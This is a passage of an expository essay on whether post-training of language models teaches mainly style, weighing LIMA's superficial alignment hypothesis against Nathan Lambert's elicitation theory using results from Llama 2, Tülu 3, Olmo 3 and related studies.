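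Two of Meta's experiments do show effects of preference training. In one, the team held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and increased the safety data from none to about 100,000. Safety scores rose markedly and helpfulness scores held steady, although the scores came from Meta's own reward models. In the other, the team sampled 25 answers to each of 20 prompts at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). After RLHF, answers to factual questions varied less, while creative answers remained diverse. Consistent answers can still be false, but this change is hard to describe as a choice of format.

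None of this shows whether Meta should have spent the money on more demonstrations instead, because it never gave SFT an equal budget. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, made that comparison on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and preference pairs, and trained on the pairs with DPO. Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, a larger share of preference pairs gave better results. Training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. This held for summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics.

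That pattern fits both LIMA's success with 1,000 demonstrations and Meta's decision to switch. Some demonstrations were still necessary in mathematics, where training a base model on preferences alone achieved little, but spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations first raised scores by 15 to 20%. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this mostly to style, since the base model tended to answer without showing its steps and the demonstrations taught it to write them out. SFT thus taught mostly style, much as in LIMA's account, and preference training then improved the model more efficiently than further SFT did.

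Meta's results are also stronger evidence for preference data than for reinforcement learning itself. Touvron and colleagues count rejection sampling fine-tuning as a reinforcement learning algorithm, but its training step is ordinary SFT on answers the reward model selected. By Meta's own measure, the model had overtaken ChatGPT by V3, before the team used PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six training rounds that kept the reward model and rejection sampling but dropped the margin from the ranking loss and replaced PPO with DPO.

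### How much training changes, token by token

Because Meta released both the base and chat models, other researchers could compare them token by token to look for the effects of post-training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* makes this comparison for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The chat model answered 1,000 prompts, and the researchers checked how the base model, given the same preceding text, ranked each token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

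The tokens that had moved further mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included the key word, "Chihuahua". Prompting alone reportedly let the 70-billion-parameter base model match or surpass Llama 2-Chat. The researchers conclude that alignment mainly teaches the style of an AI assistant.

The percentages do not establish that conclusion. In a 300-token answer, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and changing one of them can reverse a sentence's meaning or start a different line of reasoning. The base model was also given everything the chat model had written so far, so its agreement may show only that it could continue the chat model's text. The comparison also measures the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, and two models trained with SFT alone showed similarly small shifts.

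Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how such changes affect performance. They froze all of the base model except its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model. They call whatever the layer can learn "superficial", because the rest of the network stays the same. The table gives their results for school mathematics and for answers on TruthfulQA that were both true and informative.

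| Version of Llama 2 | Mathematics, 7B / 13B (%) | TruthfulQA, 7B / 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 / 6.6 | 34 / 23 |
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 4.9 / 17.7 | 41 / 50 |
| LIMA's method | 5.8 / 11.4 | 42 / 51 |
| Only the final layer changed | 14.0 / 22.6 | 66 / 55 |
| Released chat model | 23.0 / 32.4 | 68 / 71 |

On average, the final layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. It also matched the chat model on safety. It did not recover all of the chat model's ability to calculate. On one question about the price of pastries, it set out the steps correctly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694.

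The table also partly fills a gap in LIMA's evidence, because every row starts from the same base models. LIMA's method achieved much smaller gains than Meta's full training, and it made the smaller model worse on harmful requests, raising its harm score from 3.84 to 4.63, compared with 1.00 for the chat model. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Meta's training included many more demonstrations as well as preferences, but it does show that 1,000 examples left out much of what post-training can provide.

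Even purely stylistic tokens can affect whether an answer is right. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model write answers, with the 7-billion-parameter chat model supplying a word whenever the base model was unsure. The small model contributed only about a tenth of the tokens, often phrases such as "So, let's". Accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 10.0% to 46.2%, close to the large chat model's 48.5%. The small chat model scored only 25.5% alone, so much of the ability must have come from the large base model, as LIMA would predict, though the base model seldom used that ability without the added words.

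Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, found the same sensitivity after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In the two main models they studied, training left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of token positions in one and 98% in the other. Yet inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions recovered the gains in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions erased them. Training mostly changed the odds among tokens to which the base model already gave a reasonable probability, so it may have added little new knowledge while still determining whether the model reached the right answer.

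## Nathan Lambert's case that post-training is more than style

Nathan Lambert agrees with LIMA that most of a chat model's potential comes from pretraining, but he has argued since 2023 that post-training is far from superficial. He set up an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT's release and has trained open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), so he has a professional interest in the question. His teams have published data and intermediate models, so other people can check some of his claims.

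### From a blog post to a textbook

Lambert had early access to the Llama 2 report and reviewed it on its release in *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM* (2023). He considered the report the first paper to say outright that RLHF raises the ceiling on a model's performance. He wrote that other research groups called RLHF important while "kind of playing it off as a style or safety tool". But he also wrote in the same post that everything else relies on the base model's capability, and that RLHF makes the base model's knowledge available. Raising the ceiling is different from making existing knowledge available, and Lambert's later writing moves between the two claims.

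In his 2024 Interconnects blog post *How RLHF works, part 2*, Lambert expected most of RLHF's value to come from letting a model explore its own answers during training. He then gathered his arguments in the RLHF Book, which he put online in 2025 and Manning published in print in July 2026.

### Style as part of the answer

Lambert thinks the label "just style transfer" has held RLHF back because people take "style" to mean "unimportant". He argues that a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller, as *Sapiens* did, because style is closely tied to the information itself. He also cites Llama 3, which did very well on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers. He says the accepted explanation is that the model had a more fun personality.

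In one of the book's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt answer recommends practising a few times, getting some sleep and not overthinking it. A warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through, choosing one or two points that matter most, and resting. Lambert presents this as a difference in style, but the advice differs too. That supports his view that style and substance are hard to separate, but it also means the example can't isolate the effect of tone.

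A real pair of answers supports his case less strongly. *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to the book, compares explanations of RLHF from two versions of Tülu 3, a model his team built at Ai2. The version trained only with SFT wrote four paragraphs of prose. The version also trained with DPO wrote nearly twice as much, with numbered points, bold headings and lists of applications and challenges. Lambert acknowledges that the two answers contain similar information, so preference training mostly changed the layout in this example.

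Lambert's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks style has no value, but LIMA's hypothesis is about what post-training teaches, not how valuable it is. The RLHF Book itself describes preference training as mostly about style, with a smaller gain in capabilities, and says RLVR is the stage that improves performance on tasks with checkable answers.

### Whether preference training raises benchmark scores

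Lambert also argues that good preference training improves scores on tests of skill. In a 2024 post, he quotes the Llama 3 announcement, in which Meta credits training on preference rankings with large gains in reasoning and coding. According to Meta, a model sometimes produces the right reasoning for a hard question but can't reliably select it, and training on rankings teaches it to do so.

Suppose a model solves a math problem in three attempts out of ten before post-training and in seven out of ten afterwards. The model could already produce the solution, so it has learned no new mathematics, but its users get more than twice as many correct answers. A gain like this is compatible with LIMA's claim that capabilities come from pretraining, but it is much harder to describe as a choice of format.

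In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested SFT, DPO and RLVR in sequence on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. For DPO, they compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of other models. The table shows the scores of the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, after each stage.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
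| Factual recall (PopQA) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
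| Average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO raised the average by about two points, and nearly nine tenths of that gain came from AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges chat answers. The AlpacaEval score corrects for length, so longer answers alone can't easily explain the improvement, but better formatting might. The other nine scores rose by a quarter of a point on average. General knowledge and instruction following improved by two to three points, while harder mathematics fell by 3.5 and safety by 2.2. RLVR then raised the harder mathematics score by 7.4 points. For this model at least, the results fit the book's description of preference training as mainly about style better than they fit the argument that it builds skills.

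*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, contains better evidence for Lambert. Further SFT on the preferred answers from a set of preference pairs lowered the model's score on every evaluation, while DPO on the same pairs improved the model. Both methods used the same preferred answers, so the contrast with the rejected answers probably made the difference. That fits Goldberg's point that negative feedback can teach what good examples leave out.

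DPO also gave the Olmo team a better starting point for RLVR. The team ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained with SFT alone and the other with both SFT and DPO. The SFT model caught up or nearly caught up on some of the mathematics tests that RLVR targeted, but it did not overtake the DPO model on any test.

### What Lambert concedes

Lambert admits that preference training often goes wrong. He quotes a note from Alibaba's Qwen team, which he dates to 2023, reporting that DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores. In 2024 he suspected that the data were the main cause. According to his appendix, the Olmo 3 team faced a similar trade-off and chose to release a version with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over versions that did best on chat benchmarks.

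He also describes how preference training makes models long-winded. Most popular open preference datasets in 2024 relied on a model such as GPT-4 to pick the better answer, and GPT-4 tends to pick long answers and answers that resemble its own. Training a model on those choices makes it more likely to write like GPT-4. Human raters often prefer longer answers too, because they can seem more thorough on a quick read. The problem became so common that the AlpacaEval and WildBench tests added corrections for length.

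Some developers exploited these biases, whether or not they meant to. Lambert criticises papers from early 2024 that reported 7-billion-parameter models beating GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, and says these models did not perform as well in real use. His counterexample is Starling Beta, a chat model that climbed ten places on Arena after further training with a reward model and PPO. Its answers also became longer, but in a way that Arena voters found helpful.

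Using GPT-4 as a judge raises another issue besides length. If the preferences came from a language model, a better score shows what that model's preferences add, and human feedback might have added more or less.

### The elicitation theory

Lambert's general account of post-training is the elicitation theory, which holds that post-training draws out the base model's potential by amplifying its valuable behaviours. He compares this to Formula 1, where most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams, he says, gain far more during a season than from one chassis to the next.

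Lambert's main example is OLMoE, a small open model from Ai2. He credits updated post-training with raising its average score on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 between two versions. But he counts "mid-training" on high-quality web text as part of post-training, and says only that the majority of pretraining stayed the same. LIMA might reasonably attribute some of that gain to pretraining. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), Schulman similarly credited post-training with most of the roughly 100-point rise since release in GPT-4's Elo score, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons.

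The theory is very close to LIMA's hypothesis. The RLHF Book says that base models determine "the vast majority of the potential" of a final model, and that LIMA gets "some important intuitions right but for the wrong reasons". Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat tests such as AlpacaEval. Schulman told Patel that about 30 examples were enough to stop early versions of ChatGPT from claiming they could send emails or call an Uber. But Lambert says such gains don't always carry over to harder skills, which is why Meta would not train its chat models on LIMA's data alone.

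Besides disputing LIMA's corollary about small datasets, Lambert calls the hypothesis itself wrong. His evidence is that reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, after which it scores higher on a wide range of reasoning tests. He regards this as a change in behaviour, with style on top of it.

He also points to the growing amount of compute used for post-training. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning on its reasoning model R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million it had used to pretrain the underlying model. In late 2025, the reinforcement learning stage for Olmo 3.1 Think, a much smaller model, took four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU hours. Lambert expects this growth to continue, and now thinks the elicitation theory is likely to hold only for lighter recipes, such as those that specialise a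 model. In the most heavily trained models, post-training may therefore create abilities as well as draw them out.

### Do his examples refute LIMA?

Lambert's claim that small datasets fall short on harder skills has support from *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), an earlier paper by Raghavendra and colleagues. They fitted scores to the curve

P = aD^(1/b),

where P is the score, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and a and b depend on the model and task. A larger b means slower improvement. For mathematics on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, b was 7.66, so ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. The same increase in data would raise scores for instruction following by 12% or 21%, depending on the dataset, and for coding by only 10%.

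These results count against the idea that 1,000 examples are generally enough, although the small gain in coding shows that harder skills don't always need more data. The curve must also flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%. The researchers varied the number of fine-tuning examples, not preference comparisons, so their results support using more fine-tuning data but do not show that RLHF adds anything.

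The evidence from reasoning models has a similar limitation. In RLVR, a program checks each answer, so nobody has to say which of two answers is better. If RLVR creates new capabilities, that is evidence against the hypothesis that capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, but we still don't know what human preferences contribute.

It is also uncertain whether RLVR creates them. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares RLVR with SFT on the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and the same dataset. The researchers gave each model up to 256 attempts at every problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. RLVR reduced that number on four of six benchmarks, while SFT maintained or increased it on all six. On the Minerva benchmark, the RLVR model did better with one attempt (41% against 36%), but the SFT model did better with 256 (67% against 55%).

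In that experiment, RLVR made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, much as the elicitation theory would predict. SFT, supposedly the stage that teaches format, did more than RLVR to widen the range of problems the model could solve. But a comparison on one small model doesn't show what much longer training does to much larger ones, so Lambert may still be right about frontier models.

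### How much information post-training supplies

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply to Lambert by name. They say that he and Raghavendra read LIMA as predicting that a few examples will bring a model to its best possible performance. To avoid that reading, they define the complexity of a task T as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score δ with access to a model's weights θ:

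C(T_δ | θ) = min {length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ}.

The program P includes whatever someone adds to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to its weights. Under the hypothesis, a short program that can use a pretrained model is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

Their measurements show how short the program can be. Before adaptation, the three base models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones did not substantially improve on that. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations.

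They also explain post-training in these terms. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little, because strong performance was already easy to reach. The developers had included GSM8K training data in post-training, which may account for part of this effect.

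The definition defends the hypothesis by separating it from the corollary, since a short program can achieve a high score without achieving the highest one. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how short the program must be or how high the score, so what result would refute the hypothesis is unclear. One of their results also favours Lambert. The best GSM8K score they could get from the base version of the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 by any method was 58.4%, while the post-trained model scored 82.8%.

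Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, made a related argument about reinforcement learning in the company's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). In SFT, the model learns from every token of a written answer, but reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward provides only about one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt is thousands of tokens long. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained on 5.3 million attempts, would have received about 5.3 million bits.

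If the model receives so little information, a small change to it should be enough to store that information. The team tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the smallest version of LoRA has about 3 million trainable weights. In the team's reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics, it performed as well as training the whole model.

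By the same arithmetic, the gap between LIMA's dataset and Meta's is smaller in bits than in number of examples. Llama 2's annotators chose between two answers and rated their preference on a four-level scale, so each comparison had eight possible outcomes and carried at most three bits. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons therefore carried at most about 4.3 million bits, leaving aside the prompts that annotators wrote. If a demonstration has 500 tokens and each token supplies two bits, 1,000 demonstrations carry a million bits. On these assumptions, Meta had over 1,000 times as many comparisons as LIMA had examples, but only about four times as much information.

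However, a model can learn a lot from little information. A program given only the rules of chess, which fit on a page, can become an expert by playing against itself for long enough. Lambert's GPU hours measure this kind of computation, but program length and bits of reward don't. Post-training could therefore add very little information and still produce abilities that the base model could not readily use.

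### What a model represents and what it answers

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied the difference between the information a model has internally and the information it uses. He tested six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after post-training. For each, he trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a judgment from the model's internal activity, and compared the probes with the model's own answers. He measured accuracy with d′, which is zero at chance and negative when judgments tend to be backwards.

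One test used negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Italy". The probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models (a d′ of 4.54), but some of the models answered poorly. OLMo 2's answers had a d′ of 0.80, and Apertus's had a d′ of −0.88. After SFT, these scores were 3.36 and 4.54, and later stages did not improve them. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data came from Tülu 3 and included 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true.

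Post-training had the opposite effect when Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes usually classified the texts correctly, but the models' answers were often no better than chance, and post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average. He found no examples of this task in the fine-tuning data he searched.

Laubrock sees partial support for LIMA's hypothesis, because the base models already represented the information that their answers failed to use. But post-training changed whether the answers were right, partly through the early and middle layers of the network, so it changed more than output format. Where developers had released a model from each stage, most of the change came during SFT, and the preference stages usually added little. Short judgments like these are a narrow test, though, and preference training may matter more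 for the long answers that people usually compare.

Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 himself on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a news article. The extra examples raised the model's d′ on new articles from −0.30 to 4.28. They lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on short chat messages, where different features distinguish human from AI writing. The small dataset taught the model to judge news articles, but the model then misapplied what it had learned to chat messages. This is close to Lambert's complaint about what small datasets can achieve.
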